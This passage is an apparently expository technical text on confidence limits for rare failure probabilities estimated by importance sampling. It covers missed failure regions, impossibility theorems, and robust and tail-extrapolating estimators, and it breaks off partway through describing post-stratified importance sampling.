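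It may also be unclear whether runs that agree share an error. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability, about 6 × 10⁻⁵, that random changes to an image classifier's parameters push its loss above a limit. For their three most consistent proposals, the coefficient of variation over 20 runs of 100,000 draws was between 0.6% and 0.9%, but the estimates differed from a plain Monte Carlo reference by about 5%. If that reference used 5 × 10⁷ draws, as the paper's general description implies, its standard error is about 1.8%. Either the reference is unusually far off or all three proposals miss some of the same failures, and more runs of the same kind could not show which.

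### Several short runs or one long run

With a fixed proposal, the average of ten ordinary estimates from 1,000 draws each equals the estimate from a single run of all 10,000 draws, so splitting the sample does not reduce accuracy if the tester reports the mean. At θ = 5, half of these averages are above about 0.90, whereas the median of the ten runs centres on 0.83. The t-interval is typically about 15% wider than the normal interval because its multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96.

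Splitting the draws into short runs has other drawbacks that depend on the method. The bias of the self-normalised estimator is proportional to 1/n, so each of ten short runs has about ten times the bias of one long run with the same total number of draws, and averaging the runs does not remove it. The k-hat diagnostic needs many tail draws, so with a fixed proposal the tester should compute it from the pooled weights. In randomised quasi-Monte Carlo, unlike with independent draws, the error falls faster with the length of a run than with the number of runs, so *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* favours a few long runs.

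Fitting the proposal usually takes the most computation. Ten complete repetitions need ten pilot samples, and if the total number of pilot simulations is fixed, each proposal may be worse than one fitted to all of them. In the wind-turbine study, a new pilot sample for each of the 50 runs would have added about 490 hours of simulation. A tester who can't run that many simulations can still refit a few times to check whether the proposals differ.

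### Runs from different proposals

Running proposals built in different ways is a stronger check than changing the seed. Every proposal that covers the failures gives an unbiased estimate of the same p, so a disagreement too large for the standard errors to explain means that at least one estimate or standard error is wrong. Because weighted failures are never negative, Markov's inequality shows which estimate to doubt first. The chance that an ordinary estimate exceeds t times p is at most 1/t, whatever the proposal, but no such limit applies to estimates that are too low. If one of two estimates is 50 times the other, the lower one can be right only if the higher one was an accident with a probability of at most 2%. (With several runs, the limit for the highest is the number of runs divided by t.)

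However, the proposals must differ in how they search. In the three-region problem at a threshold of 4.5, Gao and Karniadakis also tried six components instead of three, and the error of the mean rose from 24% to 31%. Their method, which explores with a heavy-tailed distribution early in the fitting and removes superfluous components, reduced it to 8%. Comparing the three-component and six-component runs would have done little to reveal the missing region, because both searches used the same light-tailed components.

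Comparing runs is still necessary when theory guarantees finite variance. Lorek and colleagues prove that importance sampling from a Gaussian mixture has finite variance for a Gaussian target if every component is wide enough. But the 20 estimates from one of the methods with this constraint varied substantially on two of the seven problems, including the image classifier.

### Reusing the adaptation samples

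Many adaptive methods combine the estimates from all their stages instead of discarding the draws used for fitting. This makes the stages dependent, because earlier draws determine later proposals. Owen and Zhou (2019), in *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling*, show that this dependence is harmless if each stage weights its new draws by the proposal that produced them and the tester chooses each stage's share of the combined estimate in advance. Each stage's estimate is then unbiased given everything before it, so the estimates are uncorrelated and their variances add. Owen and Zhou recommend a share proportional to √k for stage k. If the variance of stage k falls as k^(−y), with y between 0 and 1, this gives at most 12.5% more variance than the best possible shares.

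They warn against the more obvious choice of weighting each estimate by the inverse of its estimated variance, because low estimates tend to come with low estimated variances and would count for too much. For the three samples from the earlier table at θ = 5, the plain average of the estimates is 0.92, but inverse-variance weighting gives the highest estimate only 2% of the total weight and lowers the average to 0.81. If a stage has no failures, its estimated variance is zero and its weight is undefined.

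Some methods also recompute the weights of all earlier draws after each stage. The weight of a draw then depends on later draws, and Owen and Zhou note that this complicates even a proof that the estimate converges to p. Chen and Choe point out that the draws in their two-stage method are no longer independent and identically distributed, and they leave confidence intervals for future work. Repeating the whole estimate avoids this problem because runs that share no draws, including pilot draws, are independent of each other even if the draws within each run are not.

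If the draws come from a Markov chain, in which each draw depends on the one before, you can save computation by cutting one long run into consecutive batches and treating each batch average as the estimate from a separate run. *Estimating standard errors for importance sampling estimators with multiple Markov chains* (2015) uses a toy example to confirm that the resulting standard error is consistent. The batches must be long enough to be nearly independent. They also share one proposal, so their spread does not include the variation from fitting it.

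## What no diagnostic computed from the sample can detect

Repeated runs agree when they all miss the same failures. The missed-region example shows this problem in a case simple enough to calculate exactly.

### The missed-region example

The input X is standard normal, and the system fails when |X| > 3. Half of the failures lie above 3 and half below −3, and p = 0.0027. The tester knows only about the failures above 3 and draws n = 10,000 inputs from a normal proposal with mean 3 and variance 1. The importance weight is

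w(x) = exp(4.5 − 3x),

which is 0.011 at x = 3, smaller beyond it, and about 730,000 at x = −3.

About half of the draws exceed 3 and fail. A draw below −3 lies at least six standard deviations from the proposal's mean, which has probability 10⁻⁹, so only about one run in 100,000 contains such a draw. All other runs estimate only the upper half of p. A typical run reports 0.00135 ± 0.00005, which is half the true value. The diagnostics based on the weighted failures all look good:

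| Diagnostic | Typical value |
|---|---|
| Reported relative standard error | 1.8% |
| Effective sample size of the weighted failures, n_f | 2,280 |
| Share of the largest weighted failure | 0.08% |
| k-hat of the weighted failures | well below 0 |
| Spread between repeated runs | about 2% |

The k-hat is negative because the failing weights in the sample have an upper limit of 0.011.

The true standard error depends on the mean of Z², which is the integral of p(x)²/q(x) over the failing inputs. Here p(x)²/q(x) equals e⁹ · φ(x + 3), with φ the standard normal density, so the two sides contribute

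above 3: e⁹ · ∫₃^∞ φ(x + 3) dx = 8,103 × 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 8.0 × 10⁻⁶,

below −3: e⁹ · ∫₋∞^−3 φ(x + 3) dx = 8,103 × ½ = 4,052.

With only the upper side, the standard error from 10,000 draws would be 0.000025, which is what the tester reports. With both sides it is 0.64, about 25,000 times as large. A draw below −3 adds at least 73 to the estimate, and 137 on average, although the quantity being estimated is a probability and can't exceed 1. The estimator is unbiased only because these impossible estimates occur in one run out of 100,000.

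Diagnostics that use all the weights, including those of inputs that do not cause failures, do give a warning. About a quarter of the target distribution lies below the typical lowest draw, so the average weight tends to fall short of 1, and k-hat for all the weights is around 1. But the tester would get the same warning if the system failed only above 3, even though the estimate would then be excellent. The warning shows that the proposal rarely samples a large part of the target, but not whether that part contains failures.

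### Different systems, same data

A missed region can contain far more than half of the failures. The table compares three systems that a tester might examine with the same proposal. The last column gives the share of runs in which all 10,000 draws have the same outcomes as they would for the first system.

| The system fails when | Failure probability | Runs with the same outcomes |
|---|---|---|
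| X > 3 | 0.00135 | – |
| X > 3 or X < −3 | 0.0027 | 99.999% |
| X > 3 or X < −1.5 | 0.068 | 97% |

Any procedure that uses only the draws, their weights and their outcomes gives the same result for the same data. Suppose its upper limit has 95% coverage whatever the system. For the third system, the limit must then be at least 0.068 in 95% of runs. Since the first system produces the same data in all but about 3% of runs, its upper limit must also be at least 0.068 in more than 91% of runs, which is 50 times its true failure probability. No cleverer diagnostic can avoid this. (A hundred plain draws would typically contain about seven failures of the third system.)

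### The theorem of Bahadur and Savage

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved a much more general result of this kind. It implies that if a procedure always produces a finite interval, then at any sample size there are distributions with finite variance for which its coverage of the mean is arbitrarily close to zero.

Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, restates the theorem and its conditions. Every distribution in the class must have a finite mean, every real number must be the mean of some distribution in the class, and any mixture of two distributions in the class must also belong to it. The theorem still holds if the procedure uses randomness or decides after each draw whether to continue sampling. A one-sided interval also fails if its bound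 is finite.

To prove this, suppose we start with any distribution with mean m and replace one millionth of it with a single value at m + 1,000,000 · D. The new mean is m + D, but 99% of samples of 10,000 draws do not contain the new value and look exactly like samples from the original distribution. D can be any number, so an interval that stays valid for all these distributions would have to contain every possible mean.

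This does not contradict the central limit theorem, because the number of draws that the normal interval needs depends on the distribution, and no single n is large enough for every distribution.

Weighted failures do not satisfy all the conditions, because Z is never negative and its mean is a probability. The interval from 0 to 1 therefore always contains the mean. Non-negativity also makes a useful lower limit possible, but a rare, very large value of Z can still raise the mean, so the problem of the upper limit remains.

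### The variance that a sample can show

Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, worked out what a tester must assume to get a valid interval, and how long the interval must then be. They classify distributions with finite variance by a number α between 0 and 1. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the data, let ξ = (Z − μ)/σ, and let δ be the permitted share of misses, 0.05 for a 95% interval. Then α is the largest γ (strictly, the supremum) for which

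E[ξ² · 1(ξ² ≤ nγ/log(1/δ))] ≥ γ,

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Since ξ² has mean 1, the left side is the share of the variance that comes from values below a certain size. Roughly speaking, α is the share that comes from values moderate enough for a sample of n draws to represent them properly. For any fixed distribution, α approaches 1 as n grows.

Their main theorem has two parts. If the tester knows a lower limit for α, an interval with coverage of at least 1 − δ exists, and its length is at most a constant times

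σ√(log(1/δ)/(nα)).

The tester need not know σ, but nα, which Hammouda and colleagues call the effective sample size, must exceed a constant times log(1/δ). No procedure with this coverage for every distribution in the class can give an interval shorter by more than a constant factor, even on data from a much easier distribution. A tester who wants to allow for α = 0.01 therefore needs an interval about ten times as long as for α = 1, even if the precaution was unnecessary.

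In the missed-region example with 10,000 draws, α is 2 × 10⁻⁹, so this effective sample size is 0.00002, while n_f is typically 2,280. If the system failed only above 3, α would be 1, but the data would be the same in 99.999% of runs. The tester therefore cannot learn α from the data.

The general proof uses a pair of mixtures. The following version uses 10,000 draws and puts the rare value above the mean, as for importance weights, instead of below it.

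- In the first mixture, 99.985% of the probability is a normal distribution with mean −0.12 and standard deviation 1. The rest is a single value of about 816, which raises the overall mean to 0 and the standard deviation to about 10. Here α is about 0.01.
- The second mixture has the same normal part, but its rare value is 0. The overall mean is −0.12, the standard deviation is 1, and α is close to 1.

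A sample from either mixture contains 1.5 rare values on average, and 22% of samples contain none. Without a rare value, the sample comes from the same normal distribution in both cases, and its average has a standard error of 0.01. An interval of the usual length around −0.12 would exclude 0, the mean of the first mixture, in nearly all of these samples. It would therefore miss that mean in about 22% of all samples from the first mixture, far more than the permitted 5%. So an interval valid for the first mixture must often extend to 0 even when the data come from the second.

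Hammouda and colleagues stress that such rare values are not errors to be removed. In their illustration, the rare component makes up 1.5% of the population, or about three of the 200 observations, and removing these would change the quantity being estimated.

The same problem affects the variance, σ². A tester can compute a lower limit for σ² that is valid for every distribution with finite variance, but an upper limit requires knowledge of α. Extreme weights in a sample are therefore evidence that the variance is large, but their absence doesn't show that it is small.

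The theorem extends to infinite variance if the moment of order 1 + β is finite for some β up to 1, but the length then shrinks only as (nα)^(−β/(1 + β)). In the narrow-proposal example at θ = 5, moments below order 1.25 are finite, so β/(1 + β) can be just under 0.2. This is consistent with the slow rate n^(−(1−k)) at which the estimate's error shrinks.

Hammouda and colleagues tested their interval on mixtures with α of 1, 0.25 and 0.1, assuming a lower limit of 0.25 on α each time. The interval kept its stated coverage in all three cases, while Student's t-interval fell short on the harder ones. The result at 0.1 is encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee it, because the true α was below the assumed limit. In the missed-region example, an assumed limit of 0.25 would be more than 100 million times too high, and the data would not reveal the error.

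### A valid lower limit

Z is never negative, so unseen values can only add to the mean, and a tester can state a lower limit for p without knowing anything about the missing part. The simplest limit is p̂/20, which has at least 95% coverage by Markov's inequality. The lecture page *Lower confidence bounds for the mean via Markov’s Inequality* notes that this limit is very loose and does not improve as n grows. In the missed-region example, the limit is typically 0.00007.

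The same page describes a much better limit based on the whole distribution of the sample. With probability at least 95%, the true share of values at or below x exceeds the observed share by at most √(ln(20)/(2n)) for every x simultaneously. The limit is the smallest mean compatible with this bound, which is the sample average after setting that fraction of the observations, starting with the largest, to zero. For 10,000 draws, the fraction is 1.2%. In the missed-region example, the limit is about 0.0012, only 10% below the estimate, and it is valid wherever else the system may fail.

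This lower limit is still valid when the weights have heavy tails, but it is less precise. In the narrow-proposal example at θ = 5 with 1,000 draws, the tester must set the largest 3.9% of the values to zero. Those values account for about half of the mean, so the lower limit is typically just under half of p.

A simulation on the page compares this limit with one based on Student's t. In the hardest case, 99.9% of the values were exactly 1 and the rest were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 25 draws, the t-based lower limit was valid in only 2% of 10,000 samples, because almost every sample was all ones, which gave a standard error of zero. The distribution-based limit was valid in every sample.

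Mineiro (2022), in *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean*, constructed a lower limit that is valid at all sample sizes simultaneously, so the tester can check it after every draw and stop at any time. Its distance from the mean shrinks to zero as the data accumulate, and the method works even when the variance is infinite.

For a safety test, however, a lower limit on the failure rate is less useful than an upper limit, because it can show that a system fails too often but not that it fails rarely enough.

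### The case for ignoring minor regions

Bai and colleagues are more optimistic about missed regions, since they consider variance too strict a standard when those regions contribute little to p. Their alternative, probabilistic efficiency, concerns the error directly. They consider a sequence of ever rarer failures and let n grow more slowly than any power of 1/p. A proposal is strongly efficient if the relative error then shrinks to zero with any fixed probability short of 1. It is weakly efficient if the relative error merely stays below some limit less than 100%. For strong efficiency, they give three sufficient conditions:

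1. The missed region's share of the failure probability goes to zero.
2. The proposal estimates the rest efficiently, in the usual sense based on variance.
3. The expected number of draws that land in the missed region goes to zero.

Under the third condition the sample must almost never contain the missed failures, because a single one, with its huge weight, would ruin the estimate. Write p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities of the covered and missed failures, V for the variance of Z/p₁ when only the covered failures count, and q₂ for the probability that a draw lands in the missed region. With probability at least 1 − ε, the relative error is then at most

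√(V/(n(ε − nq₂))) + p₂/p.

In the missed-region example with ε = 0.05, this is 8% + 50%. The proposal is weakly efficient because p₂/p stays at one half no matter how rare the failure becomes.

Bai and colleagues also prove that the conditions hold for a broad class of light-tailed problems with a finite number of dominating points (the most likely failure in each part of the failure region). Shifting the proposal towards the most likely dominating point is enough unless several tie for most likely, in which case the proposal must mix shifts towards all of them.

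In one example, a sum of independent terms fails if it is too high or too low. The low side contributes 0.8% of the failure probability with 10 terms, but only 0.0002% with 30. None of ten million draws from a one-sided proposal, which targets the high side, landed on the low side. The variance of the one-sided estimator goes to infinity as the number of terms grows, yet its estimates from 10,000 draws were very similar to those from a method that covers both sides.

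Moving the lower failure region in the missed-region example shows where the argument holds. For the last column, we treat the estimate as normally distributed around the probability of the upper region.

| Lower region begins at | Its share of the failures | True standard error | Coverage of the 95% normal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 50% | 0.64 | 0% |
| −3.5 | 15% | 0.50 | 0% |
| −4 | 2.3% | 0.36 | 75% |
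| −5 | 0.02% | 0.14 | 95% |

The true standard error is very large in every row, for good and bad estimates alike, so Bai and colleagues are right that variance is a poor guide here. But coverage can be poor even when the error in the estimate is small. Missing 2.3% of the failures reduces coverage to 75%, because the reported standard error is only 1.8%. With 100,000 draws, the interval would be narrower but still centred on the same wrong value, and coverage would fall to about 2%.

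Bai and colleagues acknowledge that because their theory requires a moderate n, a tester cannot simply add draws to improve the result. They present probabilistic efficiency as a complement to the usual criteria, for problems in which finding every dominating point is infeasible, and they advise using the usual criteria where possible.

They also warn about underestimation, using an example similar to the missed-region one. With the input rescaled to a standard normal, the system fails above 4 or below −4.04, and the proposal has mean 4. A sample of 1,000 draws almost certainly misses the lower region, so the estimate is about 46% too low. The proposal is strongly efficient in theory, because the lower region is slightly less likely than the upper one and its share of the failure probability vanishes as both thresholds move outwards in proportion. But that share doesn't fall below 5% until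 the failure probability is down to about 10⁻⁶⁵.

Bai and colleagues consider an error of 46% arguably acceptable, since the estimate still has the right order of magnitude. That may be true for some purposes, but only if the most likely failures have been found, which cannot be determined from the sample. For the system that also fails below −1.5, they were not found, and the estimate is too low by a factor of 50. Bai and colleagues call for diagnostics that would detect underestimation, but these would need information from outside the sample.

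### Knowledge that restores an upper limit

The most direct remedy is a known upper bound on Z. The result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures* does not apply to data confined to a known interval, because a rare value can then move the mean only by a limited amount. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* gives confidence limits for such data that are valid at every sample size and improve on Anderson's 1969 method. The missed-region example has no such bound, because the weight grows without limit as x falls, but a defensive mixture would provide one.

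A known bound on a moment of Z also works, if it is small enough. The tester can often calculate one without running the system, since Z never exceeds w and the mean of w² depends only on the target and the proposal. In the missed-region example the mean of w² is e⁹, or 8,103, so the standard error from 10,000 draws could be as high as 0.90. This bound is valid but too large to be useful for estimating a probability. From it, the tester can see before the first draw that this proposal cannot support an upper limit without some knowledge of where the system fails.

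A proof that rules out failures in even part of the input space can provide that knowledge. Suppose the tester proves that no input below 2 causes a failure. Then Z cannot exceed 0.22, and the true standard error from 10,000 draws is at most 0.0005. If the proof covers only inputs below 0, the standard error could still be 0.03, which is more than ten times the failure probability.

Such proofs are hard to obtain for learned systems. In their experiment with the digit classifier, Bai and colleagues used integer programming to find the most likely misclassified input, excluded the half-space beyond it, and repeated the search on the remainder. Each completed step proves that no remaining failure is more likely than the one just found. It does not limit the combined probability of the remaining failures, which can be large in 784 dimensions even if each one is unlikely. They also stopped the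 search before it was complete.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, address the same concern, that importance sampling for black-box systems can underestimate the failure probability without any diagnostic detecting it. They construct a sampler with a certificate that allows them to estimate bounds on the probability accurately, rather than aiming for a precise estimate of the probability itself.

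## Intervals from truncated, robust or modelled weights

If a sample has heavy-tailed weights with no useful bound, a tester can still change how the interval is computed from it. Some methods limit the influence of the largest weights, which makes the estimate vary less but usually lowers it. Others fit a curve to the largest weights and add an estimate of what even larger, unsampled weights would contribute, which can raise the result far too much.

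### Capping the largest weights

In 2008 Ionides proposed capping every weight at √n times the average weight. As *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* explains, the capped estimator has finite variance whenever the weights have a finite mean. Vehtari and colleagues add that its mean squared error goes to zero under weak conditions, but that the cap biases the largest weights downwards. In the ordinary estimator this can only lower a failure probability. (In the self-normalised estimator, capping the weights of inputs that do not fail shrinks the denominator, so the estimate can also rise.)

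In the narrow-proposal example, a cap at √n times p removes this share of the mean:

k · ((1 − k)/√n)^((1−k)/k).

At k = 0.5 and 1,000 draws, the loss is below 1%. At k = 0.8, it is 23% with 1,000 draws and still 13% with 100,000, and reducing it tenfold takes 100 million times as many draws. The estimator is consistent, but this helps little at any realistic sample size.

The next table shows the effect of the cap on the three earlier samples of 1,000 draws at θ = 5, which differ only in their largest value. All values are in units of p.

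| Largest R | Ordinary estimate and 95% interval | Capped estimate and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.79 (0.65 to 0.93) | 0.76 (0.65 to 0.87) |
| 87 | 0.83 (0.63 to 1.04) | 0.76 (0.65 to 0.88) |
| 400 | 1.15 (0.36 to 1.94) | 0.78 (0.65 to 0.92) |

The capped estimates agree much better, and all three of their intervals miss the true value. Two of the ordinary intervals contained it.

A tester who knew a moment of the weighted failures could add the removed part back, because for any cap c and any β > 0

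E[R · 1(R > c)] ≤ c^(−β) · E[R^(1+β)].

But this correction is very loose. With 1,000 draws at k = 0.8, it is about 0.97p, four times the amount the cap removed, even with the best β and an exactly known moment.

Liang, Jiang and Fu (2025), in *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling*, make the best theoretical case for truncation. Let δ be the permitted probability that the error exceeds its bound. They prove that the ordinary estimator's bound grows as a power of 1/δ, and that for some pairs of distributions the error itself grows that fast. If the weights have finite variance, reducing δ tenfold while keeping the same bound takes ten times as many draws. If only moments below order 1.25 are finite, as at k = 0.8, it takes more than 10,000 times as many. Truncating the weights at a limit suited to the sample size makes the bound grow only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

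Truncation achieves this gain mostly by removing the ordinary estimator's rare, large overestimates. It makes the common underestimates, which matter more here, slightly worse. Liang and colleagues consider a different use, in which the tester must reuse old simulations for a new target and wants a small mean squared error.

### Clipping with an allowance for what it removed

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, also discard information from the largest weights, but they widen the interval to account for it. They wanted to predict how the Bing search engine's advertising system would have performed under different settings. Their method sets every weight at or above a limit c to zero. For a failure probability, define

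p_c = E_q[Z · 1(w < c)] and V_c = E_q[w · 1(w < c)].

Here p_c is the part of the failure probability that survives clipping, and V_c is the target probability of all inputs with weights below c, whether they fail or not. The missing part, p − p_c, is the target probability of failing inputs with weights of at least c. It cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed the target probability of *all* inputs with such weights, which is 1 − V_c. Therefore

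p_c ≤ p ≤ p_c + (1 − V_c).

The tester estimates p_c and V_c by the sample averages p̂_c and V̂_c. Both are averages of bounded values, so the central limit theorem or an empirical Bernstein bound gives error limits ε and ξ for them. Two intervals follow, each with coverage 1 − δ:

outer: p̂_c − ε ≤ p_c ≤ p̂_c + ε,

inner: p_c ≤ p ≤ p_c + (1 − V̂_c + ξ).

Adding them gives an interval for p with coverage of at least 1 − 2δ:

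p̂_c − ε ≤ p ≤ p̂_c + ε + (1 − V̂_c + ξ).

A wide outer interval means that the sample is too small, so the tester should draw more from the proposal. If the inner interval is wide, the proposal rarely reaches part of the target, and the tester should change the proposal instead of drawing more from it.

In the missed-region example, this is the first method whose upper limit allows for the failures below −3. Bottou and colleagues set c to the fifth-largest weight, which is typically about 230 with 10,000 draws. That clips every input below about −0.3, or 38% of the target distribution. With the allowance for error in V̂_c, the 95% interval runs from 0.0013 to about 0.49. It contains the true value of 0.0027, but its upper limit is too high to be useful for a safety test.

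The limit is so high because the method must assume that every clipped input might fail. To show that p is near 10⁻⁵, the tester would need a proposal under which inputs with large weights make up at most about 10⁻⁵ of the target, and would need to know V_c to about the same precision. A proposal that produces only failures cannot show this, because V_c is then at most p and the upper limit is about 1.

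Reporting only the outer interval would be much worse than not clipping. In the middle sample of the table above, dropping the five largest values lowers the estimate from 0.83 to 0.65, and the reported standard error is only 0.03. Bottou and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory requires choosing c before seeing the data, so setting c to the fifth-largest weight slightly violates this requirement.

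Their own application was far easier than estimating the probability of a rare failure. They randomised a pricing threshold on 22 million search pages over five weeks, then used the weights to predict clicks, revenue and the number of prominent advertisements at other thresholds. The predictions closely matched the results from a separate group of pages with thresholds about 18% lower. The inner intervals widened sharply for hypothetical thresholds outside the randomised range.

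### Median-of-means

Statisticians who study heavy-tailed data have developed averages that resist extreme values. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, survey them. Median-of-means divides n draws into b blocks of equal size, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. If the variance σ² is finite, Chebyshev's inequality puts each block average within 2σ√(b/n) of the mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off only if at least half of the blocks are, which has probability at most exp(−b/8). With b = 8 ln(1/δ), rounded up, this gives

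|estimate − mean| ≤ σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ.

For 95% confidence, the tester needs 24 blocks, and the median-of-means interval is the estimate plus or minus 9.8σ/√n, five times as wide as the normal interval with the same σ. Chebyshev's inequality, applied to the ordinary average, gives plus or minus only 4.5σ/√n. The median-of-means interval is narrower than Chebyshev's only at confidence levels above about 99.4%.

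The method also works when the variance is infinite. If M is the central moment of order 1 + β, for some β up to 1, then about 8 ln(2/δ) blocks give an error of at most

8 · (12 M^(1/β) ln(1/δ)/n)^(β/(1+β)).

Lugosi and Mendelson also show that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor for every distribution with the same moment. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) obtains the same rate with a one-sided moment in place of M.

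In the narrow-proposal example at θ = 5, median-of-means avoids the ordinary average's occasional large overestimates but is almost always too low. With 25,000 draws split into 25 blocks of 1,000, the estimate exceeds the true value p only if at least 13 block averages do. Each block average is too low about 80% of the time, so this happens in about one experiment in 2,700. The estimate typically lies between 0.77p and 0.90p. The ordinary average of the same draws has a median of about 0.91p across experiments, but it exceeds 1.5p in about 2.5% of them.

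The guarantee holds because the interval is so wide. Even with the exact moment and the best choice of β, the permitted error for these 25,000 draws is about six times the failure probability p, so the interval runs from zero to nearly 7p. Many testers would accept such an upper limit for a very rare failure, but they would have to know M, which depends on the part of the tail missing from the sample.

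If the third moment is finite, the tester can use far more blocks, and the estimate becomes approximately normal as long as the number of blocks grows more slowly than √n. Its standard error is then about 25% larger than that of the ordinary average. But a finite third moment requires k below 1/3, where the normal interval already works in the limit.

### Catoni's estimator and the trimmed mean

The ordinary average is the value y for which the deviations Zᵢ − y add up to zero. Catoni's estimator instead solves

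Σ ψ(a(Zᵢ − y)) = 0, with ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x).

ψ(x) is nearly x for small x, so moderate draws count as usual, but it grows only logarithmically for large x, which limits the effect of a huge draw. The parameter a, which depends on σ, sets where this change happens. With the right a, the 95% interval extends about 2.7σ/√n to either side, which makes it 39% wider than the normal interval, and no estimator can have a better leading constant. If the tester knows only an upper bound for σ, the result holds with that bound in place of σ. *A generalized Catoni's M-estimator under finite α-th moment assumption* (2020) extends the method to infinite variance.

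The need to know σ is a serious obstacle for importance weights. In one version of the narrow-proposal example, inputs more than 10 beyond the threshold do not fail, so the variance is finite. With the correct σ and 1,000 draws, a is about 10⁻⁷ in units of 1/p. Even a draw of 400p is well within the range where ψ(x) is nearly x, so Catoni's estimator practically equals the ordinary average. The guaranteed error is about 72,000p, or 0.72. If the tester instead uses the standard deviation of a typical sample, the estimator reduces the influence of large draws, which lowers the estimate, and the guarantee no longer applies.

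Some estimators do not need σ. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) notes that Lee and Valiant found one in 2022 that achieves Catoni's constant. But σ still determines the width of an interval, and the result of Hammouda and colleagues in the previous section means that the tester cannot get an upper limit for σ from the sample without assuming something about the tail.

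The trimmed mean is the most familiar alternative, and it can be the most harmful one for weights. In the version that Lugosi and Mendelson analyse, the tester uses half of the data to set a lower and an upper limit, moves any value in the other half that falls outside these limits to the nearer one, and averages the results. For 95% confidence and 1,000 draws in each half, the upper limit is roughly the 27th-largest value. At θ = 5, this limit is about 3.6p, and applying it removes 39% of the mean.

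Lugosi and Mendelson also show that, without further assumptions, no single estimator can have this kind of guarantee at widely different confidence levels. The number of blocks, the parameter a and the trimming limits all depend on δ, so the tester must fix the confidence level first. A 99% interval may therefore have a different centre from a 95% interval.

### Adding an estimated tail

Instead of reducing the influence of the largest draws, a tester can use them to estimate the part of the mean that lies beyond the sample. Peng proposed such an estimator in 2001, which Brahimi, Meraghni and colleagues (2012), in *A Bias-reduced Estimator for the Mean of a Heavy-tailed Distribution*, restate. Let u be the largest value outside the top M, and let k_H be the Hill estimate of the tail index from those M values. A power law with index k has mean u/(1 − k) above u, so the estimator is

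(1/n) · (sum of all values up to u) + (M/n) · u/(1 − k_H).

For k between 1/2 and 1, this estimator is approximately normal in large samples, although the ordinary average is not. With α = 1/k, its standard error is

(u√M/n) · √(α/((α − 1)⁴(2 − α))).

The factor (α − 1)⁴ makes the error very large as k approaches 1. The next table shows this for 1,000 draws at θ = 5 with M = 100. Only the Hill estimate varies, from two standard errors below the true k of 0.8 to two above, while the other draws are at their typical values. Values are again in units of p, and the interval ends at zero where the formula gives a negative limit.

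| Hill estimate | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.57 to 0.87 |
| 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.07 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.49 to 1.51 |
| 0.88 | 1.42 | 0 to 2.95 |
| 0.96 | 3.52 | 0 to 18.4 |

The typical estimate is now correct, and by this rough calculation the interval contains the true value in about 89% of experiments, compared with 47% for the normal interval. Nearly all the intervals that miss are still too low, because a low Hill estimate reduces both the estimate and its standard error. In about 1% of experiments the Hill estimate is 1 or more, and the method gives no result.

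Errors in the tail index can raise the estimate much more than they can lower it, so the estimator is too high on average. Brahimi and colleagues' simulations show this at sample sizes of 500 to 2,000, for a distribution with k = 0.67. Their estimator, which corrects for departures from an exact power law, had a smaller bias. It is hard to tell how much smaller, because the printed table contains root mean squared errors below the corresponding biases, which is impossible.

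Peng (2004), in *Empirical-likelihood-based confidence interval for the mean with a heavy-tailed distribution*, built an interval that need not be symmetric. The method models the largest values as a power law and gives each remaining value its own unknown probability. For each candidate mean, it finds the best-fitting model with that mean. The 95% interval contains every mean for which twice the drop in log-likelihood from the best overall fit is at most 3.84.

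Peng simulated 500 samples of 1,000 values from each of several distributions. The comparison included a subsample bootstrap, which draws resamples much smaller than the original sample to avoid the ordinary bootstrap's failure under infinite variance. These are the results for the Fréchet distribution, which has a power-law tail:

| Tail index k | Peng's interval | Subsample bootstrap | Normal interval |
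|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 94.4% | 95.0% | 78.2% |
| 0.56 | 95.2% | 97.0% | 86.8% |
| 0.50 | 95.4% | 98.0% | 90.2% |
| 0.33 | 96.8% | 98.4% | 93.2% |

With 500 samples, each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the improvement at k = 0.67 is not due to chance. But Peng's 90% interval is less precise. At k = 0.56, its median endpoints were about 60% further apart than those of the normal interval, and its upper endpoint was occasionally enormous.

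Peng used the true distribution to choose the number of tail values, which favours the method in the simulations. Coverage at k = 0.5 hardly changed when this number varied between 20 and 60, but Peng calls the choice difficult in theory and in practice. The heaviest tail tested was also lighter than k = 0.8, where the factor (α − 1)⁴ is 16 times smaller than at k = 0.67.

All these intervals assume that the tail continues in the same way beyond the largest draw, so they cannot account for the failures below −3 in the missed-region example.

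### Post-stratified importance sampling

Yao and Tikhonov model the whole distribution of the weights and the relation between weight and outcome. Their method, post-stratified importance sampling, is named after a polling technique in which analysts estimate the average answer in each demographic group, then combine the averages according to each group's share of the population. In importance sampling, each group consists of inputs with the same importance weight.

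Let m(w) be the share of failures among inputs with weight w. This share is the same under the target and the proposal, because inputs with equal weights all have the same ratio of target to proposal density. If g(w) is the density of the weights under the proposal, their density under the target is w · g(w), and so

p = ∫ m(w) · w · g(w) dw.

However many dimensions the inputs have, this is an integral over one variable. The method estimates it in four steps.

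1. Regress the outcomes on the weights, or on their logarithms, with a Gaussian process (a flexible model of smooth curves). For outcomes that are either 0 or 1, the regression models the probability of a failure.
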